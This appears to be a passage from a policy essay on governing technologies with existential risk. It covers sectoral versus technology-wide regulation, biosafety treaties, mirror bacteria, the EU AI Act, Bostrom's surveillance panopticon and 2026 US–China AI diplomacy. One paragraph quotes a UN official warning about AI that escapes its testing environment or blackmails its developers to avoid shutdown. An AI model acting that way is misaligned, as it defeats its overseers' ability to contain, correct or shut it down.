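Choosing which technologies to delay requires knowing what they will do. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. A technology is easy to change while it is new, but its harmful effects are hard to foresee at that stage. By the time people can see the effects, the technology is so widespread that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge gave the example of a British royal commission that, early in the history of the car, thought the most serious problem was dust from unsurfaced roads.

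Collingridge recommended making decisions that are easy to correct later. This is sensible for cars, but correction may come too late for a technology that could end humanity. Selective delay is therefore most useful where scientists can identify the danger before the technology exists, as they did with mirror bacteria. The delay could be temporary. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) suggests that several years of differential development could be valuable if transformative AI is near.

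### Which constraints the models favour

The models most strongly support rules on the use of dangerous technologies, paid for by a growing economy. Trammell and Aschenbrenner stress that their results are not a reason to oppose regulation, since growth makes people safer partly by bringing strict regulation sooner. They would support measures against existential risk today if these were well targeted and did little to slow general progress. Bostrom describes such measures for biotechnology, including checks on laboratory staff and limiting DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored companies.

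A temporary pause makes sense before an especially risky step if people can use the time to make that step safer. A permanent halt to a technology makes sense if the world without it is safe enough and other countries also stop. Slowing all technological development makes sense only if moving faster raises transition risk by more than it lowers state risk, or if governments learn to manage new technologies at a pace that economic growth cannot speed up. The second condition is plausible, but a slowdown would then help only while governments were catching up.

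Objections to slowing technology down do not rule out measures that cover technology as a whole. Monitoring for unknown diseases, stockpiling food and reviewing new research for dangers could all reduce the risk from many technologies while development continued at its present speed.

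## Sector-by-sector prevention and technology-wide mitigation

Premise 4 is that measures reduce the risk of existential catastrophe enough only if they address technology as a whole and are taken in advance. Most safety rules meet neither condition. Governments regulate aircraft, medicines, reactors and software separately, and they often tighten the rules only after people have died. This sector-by-sector harm prevention has made many technologies much safer. Technology-wide mitigation would add measures that cover many technologies at once, including some not yet invented.

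The premise combines a claim about how many technologies a rule should cover with a claim about when it should be made. Evidence for one is not evidence for the other, because a rule for a single technology can also be made in advance.

### How sectoral prevention works

A regulator usually identifies a harm, sets a standard to prevent it, makes somebody liable for the damage, and revises the standard when an accident reveals a mistake. In 1954, for example, two Comets, the first jet airliners in commercial service, broke up in flight and killed 56 people. Investigators put another Comet in a tank of water and repeatedly pressurised its cabin until it burst. They concluded that metal fatigue had destroyed the aircraft, and engineers changed how they designed and tested later airliners.

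After an existential catastrophe, nobody would be left to revise the standard. The earlier steps also work less well, because a regulator who waits for evidence of harm may act too late, and there is no record of failures on which to base a standard.

Liability also becomes a weak incentive. Suppose a company with assets of $10 billion runs an experiment with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million. But the company cannot lose more than it owns, so its own expected loss is only $1 million, and the threat of a lawsuit gives it no reason to spend more than that on safety. If the experiment caused human extinction, nobody would be left to sue or to hear the case.

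People can still learn about a worldwide danger from smaller accidents. In 1978 a medical photographer in Birmingham, England, died of smallpox after working above a laboratory that studied the virus. Laboratories elsewhere then destroyed or handed over their samples, and within a few years only two, one in the United States and one in the Soviet Union, officially kept any. Sector-by-sector prevention can therefore work against a global danger that first causes local failures, though it is much less useful against one that gives no such warning.

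### Dangers that fall between treaties

A technology can also escape regulation because each set of rules was written for something else. In 2011 scientists engineered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread easily among ferrets. Wilson, in *Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies through International Law*, a law article from 2013, looked for a treaty that would make countries keep such a virus safely in the laboratory. He found several that came close:

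- **The Convention on Biological Diversity** requires countries to "regulate, manage or control" the risks of modified organisms, which probably covers a laboratory virus. However, it does not specify any laboratory safety measures and has no means of enforcement.
- **The Cartagena Protocol**, an addition to that convention, mostly covers organisms that cross borders. If a virus escaped and might spread abroad, the country would have to notify others, but by then the notice might be of little use. Each country also decides for itself which risks are acceptable.
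- **A supplementary protocol on liability** deals mainly with damage that has already happened. It requires action beforehand only if damage is significantly likely, which excludes improbable catastrophes.
- **The Biological Weapons Convention** bans biological agents that have no peaceful justification. Research intended to prevent disease has one, even if an accident could start a pandemic.

The United States, which does much of the world's advanced biological research, had not joined the first two treaties. Wilson concluded that no binding international agreement dealt adequately with the accidental release of an engineered organism.

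His analysis covers international law, and many countries have their own laboratory rules. These rules help, but an escape from a laboratory in the least careful country could harm all the others. This gap is a good reason for an international agreement on laboratory safety, but a weaker reason for technology-wide mitigation, because a treaty on laboratories would itself be a sectoral measure.

### Present coverage

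Rhodes and Kemp mapped the international arrangements for the main global dangers in *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (2024). They completed the map in 2019, and the last column of the table adds some later changes.

| Danger | Arrangements in 2019 | Main gap in 2019 | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Treaties on arsenals, testing and the spread of weapons; inspections | Arsenals large enough for a nuclear winter; little preparation for the aftermath | New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026 |
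| Biological weapons and pandemics | Biological Weapons Convention; international health regulations | No system for verifying compliance with the convention; weak national health systems | Members of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025 |
| Artificial intelligence | Voluntary principles; self-regulation by companies | No direct international law on human-level AI | A Council of Europe treaty and EU duties for developers of powerful models, both adopted in 2024 |
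| Solar geoengineering (reflecting sunlight to cool the Earth) | A ban on hostile use; non-binding decisions on civilian use | No binding rules for civilian research or use | Countries failed to agree on a United Nations resolution in 2024 |
| Technologies not yet invented | Scattered forecasting exercises | No established way to identify new dangers | The UN adopted a non-binding declaration on future generations in 2024 |

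Coverage is best for dangers people have already experienced, but even there the effort does not seem proportionate to the threat. The organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons had about 500 staff and an annual budget of around €70 million in 2019. The Biological Weapons Convention had a support unit of three people, although a biological weapon, unlike a chemical one, could spread by itself.

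Natural hazards show a similar mismatch. According to Rhodes and Kemp, a very large volcanic eruption happens roughly once every 17,000 years, far more often than a globally catastrophic asteroid impact. Yet space agencies have a fairly well-organised system for finding asteroids and planning how to deflect them, while no global organisation is responsible for volcanic risk. Part of the reason may be that people can deflect an asteroid but cannot stop an eruption. But nobody has the job of comparing the two risks and moving money to where it would do the most good. That job requires looking across sectors, even if specialists do all the other work.

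The existence of a treaty is also weak evidence that it works. Climate change has one of the most extensive sets of international rules on the map, but Rhodes and Kemp judge that these rules have failed to steer the world away from dangerous warming. Better coverage is therefore only a first step, whether the rules apply to one technology or to all of them.

### Limits on information, materials and access

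Many sectoral rules are meant to keep dangerous knowledge or equipment away from people who might misuse it. Bostrom thinks these rules help against some dangers but are not a general solution.

Secrecy can delay misuse, but it does not stop other scientists from making the same discovery. Bostrom calls censorship "at best a stopgap measure". In the H5N1 case, an American advisory board at first advised the researchers to leave out details that might help others repeat the work. The board could not forbid publication, and the studies appeared in 2012 after it changed its advice.

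Restricting materials has worked better for nuclear weapons, because the plants that make fissile material are hard to hide. More than 80 years after the first nuclear explosion, only nine states have nuclear weapons. The same approach would fail in Bostrom's "easy nukes" thought experiment, where the materials are already everywhere.

DNA synthesis lies between these cases. Companies that make DNA to order can check what their customers request, and these checks protect best when most people who want DNA have to order it. But Wilson found that people could already buy synthesis machines on sites such as eBay. The checks provide less protection as more people own such machines.

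The threat of punishment deters most people, but not someone willing to die in an attack. More caution can prevent accidents, though one careful laboratory makes little difference if careless ones come after it. Risk assessment reduces a danger only if somebody acts on the result.

These measures can also help for a limited time. A new biological technique might at first require rare skills and equipment, so only the staff of a few laboratories could misuse it. Bostrom suggests that screening those people could lower the risk for several years, while governments prepared for the time when anybody could use the technique.

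For more general protection, Bostrom looks to much stronger preventive policing and global governance, which together would end the semi-anarchic default condition. Both are necessary, because perfect policing within each country would not stop two governments from starting a war or make them agree to cut emissions. Such powers would bring serious dangers of their own, which Bostrom acknowledges but mostly leaves aside.

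This is probably the best argument for premise 4, since such institutions could respond to a weapon nobody had foreseen. In some of Bostrom's scenarios, they would have to exist before the invention, because there would be no time to build them afterwards. But the argument depends on what people are likely to invent. If the most dangerous technologies continue to need rare materials, large plants or big teams, controls on those will remain effective, and the case for much stronger policing will be weaker.

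### Dangers that share a cause

Different disasters can have the same cause or do the same kind of damage. For example, a nuclear war, an asteroid impact or a huge volcanic eruption could each cause famine. Food reserves would help in all three cases, but no single sector has a strong reason to pay for them. The bodies that deal with each danger concentrate mostly on prevention or early warning. They leave famine to general disaster agencies, which plan mainly for smaller natural disasters.

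The United Nations disaster-risk office and the International Science Council made a wider case for governing what such dangers have in common. Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023), in *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, the briefing note in which they did so, started from an existing list of 302 hazards. They reviewed research on global catastrophes, surveyed specialists and used 254 of the responses, and held two rounds of discussion with experts. They identified ten hazards that could grow into a global catastrophe:

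- volcanic gases and aerosols;
- deadly pandemics, antimicrobial resistance and harmful algal blooms;
- nuclear agents, radiation, infrastructure disruption and hazards from internet-connected devices;
- international armed conflict and the environmental damage it causes.

They added climate change and artificial intelligence as processes that can create or worsen many other hazards.

Many of these hazards grow exponentially or spread by themselves, cross borders, move from one system to another and overwhelm the usual emergency services. Stauffer and colleagues argue that governments should prepare for these shared features instead of treating each hazard separately. This would also help with hazards that nobody has listed. They suggest looking for "circuit-breaker" actions that could stop a disaster from growing.

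Technology-wide mitigation might target a risky property that different technologies share, such as self-copying. Engineered viruses, computer worms and the self-replicating machines that worried Bill Joy have little else in common as products, and no single regulator deals with all of them, but anyone who releases one may be unable to call it back. A general rule could require developers to show, before they make something that copies itself, that they can contain it. Biologists and programmers would still have to work out what containment meant in practice.

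The evidence for the particular list is fairly weak, because it rests on experts' opinions about which hazards might escalate rather than on measurements. It is hard to see why algal blooms belong on the same list as nuclear war. The original list also left out hazards from AI, which Stauffer and colleagues had to add. The omission supports their broader point, because a system that covers only listed hazards will miss new ones.

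### Wilson's treaty

Wilson proposed a treaty for all emerging technologies that might cause a global or existential catastrophe. It would begin with bioengineering, nanotechnology and AI, and countries could add other technologies without negotiating a new treaty for each.

He gave several reasons for preferring one treaty to many. Technologies increasingly overlap, as when a nanoparticle carries an engineered organism, and separate treaties may not cover the combination. Scientists can also move to avoid a ban. When the United States considered banning human cloning, the physicist Richard Seed threatened to do his work in Mexico or Japan. Countries that compete without common rules may sacrifice safety for speed.

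A body of scientists, lawyers, officials and representatives of the public would run the system. If it found "reasonable grounds for concern" about a technology, all member states would have to take precautions, which could include a ban until researchers knew more. The developers would have to answer the concern before continuing. If nobody could estimate the probability of a catastrophe, the body could still require modest measures against the worst case. One of Wilson's examples is an approved failsafe for any superintelligent AI that controls weapons.

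Other parts of the treaty would regulate research directly:

- Dangerous laboratories would have to register, meet common safety standards and accept inspections. Countries would limit the number of laboratories to what inspectors could handle.
- DNA synthesisers would carry electronic locators and refuse to make dangerous sequences, an idea Wilson takes from the biologist George Church.
- Scientists would receive safety training and follow a professional code, much as lawyers do.
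- Reviewers could restrict the publication of findings that might help someone cause a catastrophe.
- Special courts with scientifically trained judges would hear disputes. They would have to consider minority scientific opinions, including claims that nobody could test.

These courts would address a problem Wilson saw in the cases against the Large Hadron Collider, in which judges never considered the scientific evidence. But a duty to hear untestable claims could bring in many weak ones, so the courts would need a minimum standard of evidence, like the one Hopster proposed for precaution.

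Governments would be less willing to accept the treaty's voting rules. Wilson would let a majority or two-thirds of member states bind all the others, even when adding a new technology to the treaty. He modelled this on the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement to protect the ozone layer. Its members can vote to tighten limits on chemicals already covered, but adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. Governments would probably be even more reluctant to let other countries vote to restrict technologies with military uses.

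If countries failed to agree on the whole treaty, they could still adopt some parts separately, such as common laboratory standards or rules for DNA synthesisers. Even the full treaty would depend heavily on sectoral work, because Wilson wants specialists in each technology to write and apply the detailed rules. His proposal leaves most of the sectoral system in place and adds a common authority that can assign responsibility for a new danger.

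### The case for sectors

Specialists know how particular machines and organisms fail. An aircraft engineer can recognise a fatigue crack but isn't trained to judge whether a virus is safe. A general regulator would need both kinds of expert, and might end up as a set of sectoral agencies within one organisation.

Separate rules for each sector also make it easier to compare costs with benefits. A regulator can estimate how many deaths a better seat belt or valve will prevent and reject one that costs too much. Nobody can make a similar estimate for a rule that covers all invention. Such a rule would apply to thousands of harmless projects for every dangerous one, and some of the projects it delayed might have saved lives.

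The Montreal Protocol shows what a narrow agreement can do. It restricted a limited group of chemicals, not the whole chemical industry. Companies found substitutes, and governments tightened the limits as scientists learned more. Rhodes and Kemp consider the ozone rules effective, unlike those for climate change. Governments reached the agreement before the worst damage occurred, but scientists had already found a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and few dangers give such a clear and early signal.

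Scientists in one field can act before any sign of harm. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to pause certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The following year, biologists meeting at Asilomar, California, agreed on precautions that depended on the risk of each experiment. The American government turned these into guidelines for the research it funded, then relaxed them as the work proved safer than people had feared. A permanent ban would have prevented researchers from learning this.

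The policy analyst Adam Thierer defends "soft law", meaning rules that nobody is legally bound to follow, such as codes of conduct, technical standards and official guidance. He and two co-authors argued in *Soft Law for Hard Problems* (2018) that legislation often changes too slowly to keep up with technology. Soft law can change quickly, and it does less harm if it turns out to be a mistake. It works best when companies have their own reasons to comply, such as avoiding lawsuits or keeping customers.

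Those reasons are weaker for a rare catastrophe that would mostly hurt other people. Rhodes and Kemp cite a 2017 survey in which only 15 of 45 projects to develop human-level AI were directly involved in safety research. The survey is old, but it illustrates the problem. Even if most projects had been careful, they could not have protected the world from the careless ones. Soft law is more convincing as a way to start quickly than as the only protection against extinction.

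### Mirror life

The warning about mirror bacteria is probably the clearest recent example of a sector acting in advance. In December 2024, 38 scientists described the danger in the journal *Science* and published a technical report of about 300 pages. They thought nobody would be able to make such an organism for at least ten years. Some of them had worked towards making one, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who gave up the project.

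Scientists, funders and officials then discussed the problem at conferences in Paris and Manchester in 2025. A UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a worldwide precautionary moratorium on making mirror organisms. These steps put pressure on researchers and funders but cannot stop a laboratory that disagrees.

Biologists also disagree about how much related research to give up. Mirror-image molecules might make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and they cannot reproduce. A mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the machinery that cells use to make proteins, is a harder case. It could produce those drugs more cheaply, but it would also be an important step towards a living mirror cell. Deciding how much of this research to allow requires detailed knowledge of biology, and a general regulator would have to ask the same scientists.

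The case of mirror organisms counts against premise 4 as it stands, because people identified a possible existential danger early without any technology-wide system. It helped that established theory suggested how the harm would happen, few laboratories had the necessary skills, and no industry depended on the work. Scientists could also give up mirror organisms and keep most of the expected benefits. If a company had already been selling mirror bacteria, the warning would have met more resistance.

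Even here, sectoral action has reduced only part of the risk. The scientists' warning makes it less likely that a well-meaning laboratory will make the organism by mistake, but it does much less to stop a state or group that wants a weapon. Publishing the danger might even have given someone the idea. Protecting against deliberate misuse would require enforceable rules in every country with the necessary laboratories, and perhaps general defences in case those rules failed.

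### Artificial intelligence

AI is harder to assign to a sector, because the same model may write software, advise patients and help design molecules. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 therefore bans some uses, such as manipulating people in harmful ways, and sets strict requirements for high-risk uses, such as hiring and law enforcement. A 2026 amendment postponed these requirements to December 2027 and August 2028.

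The Act also places duties on the developers of general-purpose models, whatever people use them for. It presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Companies that follow a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025 to help them meet these duties, must consider chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the loss of human control.

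Rules for each use would miss some of these dangers. A hospital regulator can check whether a model gives good medical advice, but has no reason to ask whether it could help someone make a weapon. A model might also cause harm while its developer is still testing it, before any hospital or bank has adopted it. If many sectors rely on the same model, one flaw can affect all of them. Looking for the flaw in the model is more efficient than expecting every sector's regulator to find it.

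California politicians have argued over the same choice. In 2024 the state legislature passed a bill to prevent catastrophic harm from very advanced models, including ones that did not exist yet. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether people used them in high-risk settings. A year later he signed a narrower law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. This law also applies to models rather than particular uses, so the dispute seems to have been partly about how much to demand of developers.

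The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the fullest recent case for the sectoral approach in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the slower work of building useful products and getting people to adopt them. Hospitals, banks and power companies have to test new systems and change how they work, which gives regulators time to find and correct problems.

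Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that many defences against misuse belong outside the model. A request to a model for a persuasive email often gives no sign of whether the user is a salesperson or a fraudster. An email provider can examine the sender and the links and block fraudulent messages, whether a person or a machine wrote them. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to make society more resilient in this way, and they oppose attempts to keep powerful AI in the hands of a few companies. They consider a catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals the most speculative of the main risks.

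Narayanan and Kapoor's advice is persuasive for fraud and other harms that people can detect and survive. It is less reassuring for a model that could help someone design a deadly virus, because a single failure of the model's filter could be disastrous. Slow adoption also gives less protection if the danger comes from a developer's own tests or from a criminal, since neither depends on hospitals and banks adopting the technology. The sectoral approach is therefore more likely to work if catastrophic risks from AI develop gradually and with warning signs, which they expect but cannot guarantee.

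Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) that international law already requires states to reduce the risk that AI will cause human extinction, even though scientists disagree about how large that risk is. They argue that separate rules on matters such as privacy and consumer safety do not meet this duty.

Their argument combines precaution with the right to life. They regard the precautionary principle as a general principle of international law, no longer confined to the environment. Human rights treaties bind states, not companies, but they require states to protect people from threats to life that companies create. Human rights law also has a practical advantage, because several international courts and committees can hear complaints under it.

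Some precedents support parts of this argument. In 2011 an international tribunal said that states sponsoring seabed mining had to take precautions when there were "plausible indications of potential risks", even if the scientific evidence was insufficient. In *Tătar v. Romania* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights found that Romania had violated the right to private and family life by failing to assess certain industrial risks seriously and to inform the public.

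However, the Romanian case concerned a gold-processing plant that had already spilled cyanide, so the court was considering an actual accident. Druzin and colleagues also report disagreement about how far the precautionary principle extends. A World Trade Organization panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as a principle of general international law. In 2010 the International Court of Justice declined to use it to shift the burden of proof in a dispute over pulp mills. A court could accept that states must study the risks of AI without agreeing that they must prevent its development.

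Opponents object that the benefits of AI are certain but its existential risk is not, so governments should wait until they know more. Druzin and colleagues reply that a society that loses control of a powerful system may have no chance to correct the mistake. They add that AI is harder to contain than nuclear weapons because it consists of code that anyone with enough computing power can run. Training the most powerful models now takes large data centres that inspectors could find, so controls on equipment could still work at that stage. These controls would work less well after someone had copied a finished model.

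Druzin and colleagues say that the EU's AI Act does not directly address extinction. The Act's duties on systemic risk, and the code of practice that appeared a few months after their paper, come closer. If there is a duty to prevent extinction, laws of this kind might satisfy much of it. The duty would then be a reason to act early against the worst dangers of AI, but it would not require a single system for all technology.

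### How the approaches combine

The best balance between sectoral rules and general measures depends largely on how much of the risk of existential catastrophe comes from known technologies. Suppose sectoral rules could halve the risk from known technologies but would do nothing about the rest, while general measures, such as food reserves and monitoring for new diseases, could remove a quarter of the risk from every source. Sectoral rules would then reduce the total risk more only if known technologies accounted for over half of it.

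| Policy | Total risk if known technologies account for 6 points of the 10% | Total risk if they account for 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | 10% |
| Sectoral rules only | 7% | 9% |
| General measures only | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| Both | 5.25% | 6.75% |

The figures are invented and the sums are approximate, but they show why the choice is rarely between one approach and the other. Sectoral rules reduce the danger more than general measures do when most of it is known, and less when most of it is unknown. Combining the two works best in both columns, though whether the second set of measures is worth adding depends on its cost.

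Sectoral rules may be enough when scientists can recognise a danger in time, the danger depends on a few materials or facilities, and every country that has them agrees to common standards. Smaller accidents also help because regulators can learn from them. Ozone-destroying chemicals met most of these conditions. Mirror life may meet them too, if countries turn scientists' warning about it into enforceable rules.

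Broader measures are most useful for work that no sector can do alone, such as looking for dangers that existing rules don't cover, comparing threats, and preparing for damage that any of several disasters could cause. For unknown risks, Rhodes and Kemp give general preparation a higher priority than trying to predict the next danger, because people will need food, health care and a stable environment whatever the threat turns out to be.

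Governments could leave detailed rules to specialists and have a small international body watch for new dangers, without requiring a licence for every invention. If the body found a danger that no regulator covered, it could recommend temporary precautions until governments had assigned the technology to an existing agency or created a new one. Such a body would be much weaker than the one Wilson proposed, but more countries might agree to it. It could not stop a determined state or individual, and Bostrom thought that doing so might require much stronger powers.

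## Objections to treating technology as one global concern

Stopping a person who had found an easy way to kill millions seems to require far greater powers than a small international body would have. Many people fear those powers and so reject the argument's conclusion. Others think that rival states will never restrain themselves, that the people who define the danger speak for very few, or that talk of extinction distracts from the harm technology already does. Optimists about science think stopping the growth of knowledge is the greater danger.

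### Surveillance and world government

Bostrom argues that in a world of "easy nukes", the police would have to notice an attacker's preparations and intervene in time. He illustrates this with the "High-tech Panopticon", a name that recalls Jeremy Bentham's eighteenth-century design for a prison in which one guard could watch every inmate.

Everyone in this scenario wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones. Software analyses the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to a "freedom officer" in a monitoring station, who can question the wearer through the tag or send an inspector, the police or a drone. People may remove the tag only where other sensors can watch them, which includes most buildings and vehicles. Software blurs intimate body parts, and human supervisors help check that the officers do not abuse their position.

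Bostrom calculates that governments could monitor everyone in the world for less than 1% of world GDP if the cost fell to around $140 per person a year. That would be about $1.15 trillion a year for 8.2 billion people. He gives $140 as an affordable price, not as an estimate of the current cost. At that price, he thinks the system might save money even if it never prevented a catastrophe, because it could nearly eliminate many kinds of crime.

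It is less clear that the system would be reliable enough. If the police stopped 99.9% of the roughly 8,000 people Bostrom thinks are impossible to deter, about eight would still succeed. Civilisation could survive the loss of eight cities, but perhaps not eight releases of a virus that could kill billions.

False alarms would be another problem. Bostrom thinks that after the destruction of a few great cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. With 8,000 plotters, that would mean 800,000 innocent prisoners. If software wrongly identified one person in a thousand as a plotter, eight million innocent people would be locked up.

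Policing within each country would also not be enough, because an attacker able to kill everyone could operate from a single country that refused to watch its citizens. Bostrom compares a government that refused on privacy grounds to a failed state that shelters pirates. Some authority would have to make every country take part. That could be a world government, but he says a superpower strong enough to impose its will in an emergency would, in theory, be enough.

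Bostrom says "almost nothing" about the disadvantages of such powers, and warns readers not to conclude that he considers them weak. He does mention several. Despots could protect themselves from rebellion, and an intolerant majority could impose its beliefs on everyone else. People who thought everything they said was recorded might become timid and conventional. If a harmful ideology captured a world government, its leaders might never allow the experiments that could reveal a better way to live. Bostrom leaves open whether the benefits would outweigh these disadvantages.

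A tyranny that nobody could end might itself be an existential catastrophe. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan observed that totalitarian regimes had tended to soften when their leaders died, as China's did after Mao, and that their citizens could compare their lives with those of people in freer countries. A totalitarian world government would leave no freer countries for comparison, and constant surveillance would help its leaders find dissenters before they could organise. Caplan estimated a 5% chance that such a government would arise in the next thousand years and then last for at least another thousand.

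Suppose that without the panopticon there is a 10% chance that an invention will cause human extinction, that the panopticon would remove this risk entirely, and that permanent tyranny would be half as bad as extinction. The panopticon is then worth building only if it brings less than a 20% chance of permanent tyranny. If the chance of extinction is 1%, the limit is 2%. Caplan's estimate of the risk of tyranny is only a guess, but it shows that the risk could easily exceed 2%.

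Bostrom replies that waiting for a specific danger could be fatal, because a global surveillance system would take many years to build, while a dangerous discovery might leave only hours or days to respond. Governments could build the system early and leave most of it unused. He admits that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", which is risky even if nobody intends to use it that way. To reduce the risk, the system could require permission from several independent groups before it operated, and show officials only the information they needed. He adds that building it carefully in calm times might prevent governments from building something worse in a panic.

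The last point has some force if governments are likely to build such a system anyway. But the safeguards would have to work for as long as the system existed, and a government that captured it could probably change them. Building it now would mean accepting this danger to guard against a weapon that may be impossible. The objection does not count against narrower measures, such as tracking dangerous materials, monitoring scientists in certain laboratories and protecting whistleblowers. Bostrom suggests these as prudent first steps. They would leave some risk that only much greater powers could remove, but people could reasonably choose to live with it.

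### Whether rivals will restrain themselves

Even modest worldwide rules require governments to cooperate. A government that restrains its own scientists and companies may lose a military or economic advantage, and the danger remains if a rival keeps developing the technology. Every government can reason this way, so all may continue even if each would prefer that they all stop.

This reasoning depends on how dangerous governments think the technology is. Suppose two governments are each deciding whether to race ahead. Each counts a catastrophe as a loss of 100 units, getting ahead of its rival as a gain of 5, and falling behind as a loss of 7. Each government that races makes a catastrophe more likely, and if both race, neither gets ahead. The table gives the better choice for each government, with the approximate expected values of the better and worse choices in brackets.

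| Risk added by each country that races | If the rival holds back | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| 4 percentage points | Race (+1 against 0) | Race (−8 against −11) |
| 6 percentage points | Hold back (0 against −1) | Race (−12 against −13) |
| 8 percentage points | Hold back (0 against −3) | Hold back (−15 against −16) |

When each racer adds 4 points of risk, both governments race and end up worse off than if both had held back. At 6 points, each will hold back only if it trusts the other to do the same, so inspections could make an agreement possible. At 8 points, each would hold back even without an agreement. The objection is therefore strongest when governments think the danger is small compared with the harm of losing the race.

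Arms control treaties have both failed and succeeded. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which had no inspections, and secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme for years afterwards. The 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water worked better, partly because other countries could detect such tests from far away. It left out underground tests, which were harder to detect.

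Artificial intelligence in 2026 is a useful test because some of the people building it asked for restraint. In July the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" called for slower development. In September Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed three steps in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Outside evaluators would work inside AI companies, the companies would coordinate the pace of progress, and governments would cooperate worldwide.

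Anthropic committed to the first step, admitting evaluators, without waiting for its competitors. According to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. A company can admit evaluators without losing much to a rival that refuses. It would lose more by slowing down alone, which may be why the proposal left the pace of progress to coordination.

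The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) reports that Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, warned the Human Rights Council that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence. He asked the countries where AI is developed to agree on things it must never do, and to have independent experts verify that companies comply. He said that AI which escapes its testing environment, or blackmails its developers to avoid being turned off, is "too powerful". But the Council cannot bind states. In 2025, more than 200 public figures had asked governments to agree on binding limits by the end of 2026, and The Next Web pointed out in September 2026 that no such agreement existed.

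The American government preferred voluntary measures. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The Associated Press described it in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). No court can enforce it. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, though he also said that people had to watch it and be careful. (SI, for "super intelligence", is his administration's name for AI.)

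Chinese and US officials held their first discussion on AI in September, during a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington later that month, both governments announced that they would hold the next exchange by November and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), an article on the site ChinaTechNews, quotes both statements.

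In early November, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the United States and China to share good methods for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). But on 16 November his government tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days later. They agreed that nobody should launch a major military operation without a human being involved, according to Bessent's account in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA notes that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report, says the Chinese account stated that AI must remain under human control but mentioned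 no limits on military systems. The report adds that Xi had agreed with President Biden in 2024 that humans must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding seems to cover more kinds of operation, but nobody has said whether a commander would have to approve every attack or only the operation as a whole.

According to the Taiwanese report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (UDN), the next formal dialogue was due on 27 November. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) wrote in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the military understanding would work. So the leaders' meeting had produced a statement of principle, but no published rules or way to check compliance. An incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, and shared testing methods might reveal dangers sooner, but neither would slow AI development in either country.

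These events support the objection as a forecast about a general slowdown. Prominent developers asked for restraint and two rival governments acknowledged shared risks, yet the competition continued. But a few months is a short time for diplomacy. American, British and Soviet negotiators began talks on a test ban in 1958 and did not agree on a treaty until 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both sides. An AI disaster might also change how governments see the danger, which would put them in a lower row of the table, unless that first disaster ended humanity.

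The feasibility objection is a strong reason not to rely on a worldwide halt, but it does little to justify inaction, because some measures work without a rival's help. A country that stockpiles food, monitors wastewater for new diseases or develops vaccines protects its own people whatever others do. Shulman and Thornley's package of such measures passed a cost-benefit test that counted only American lives.

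### Who decides what counts as a catastrophe

If governments agreed to act, somebody would have to decide what to prevent. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that a small, unrepresentative group has made this decision for everyone else. They call the group's outlook the "Techno-Utopian Approach" and identify three beliefs behind it. Total utilitarianism holds that people should create as much well-being as possible, including by bringing more happy people into existence. Transhumanism holds that it would be valuable to develop beings with longer and richer lives than humans have. Strong longtermism holds that the effects of some decisions on the far future can matter more than their effects on people alive now.

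These beliefs affect what counts as an existential catastrophe. Under Bostrom's definition, humanity suffers one if it never reaches "technological maturity", roughly the greatest possible control over nature. Cremer and Kemp imagine people who live sustainably and fairly for the next billion years without major technological progress. Bostrom's definition puts this future in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. Most people would probably find that very strange, and some would consider such a future a success.

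Cremer and Kemp offer some evidence that the outlook is rare. In one survey, only 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. A 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association received 760 responses, 90% of them from men. Neither survey measured what the public believes about the future, and the second is old. Cremer and Kemp have stronger evidence about the outlook's influence. The main research centres are at a few elite universities, rich donors provide much of the money, and researchers have advised the British government and contributed ideas to a report by the UN Secretary-General.

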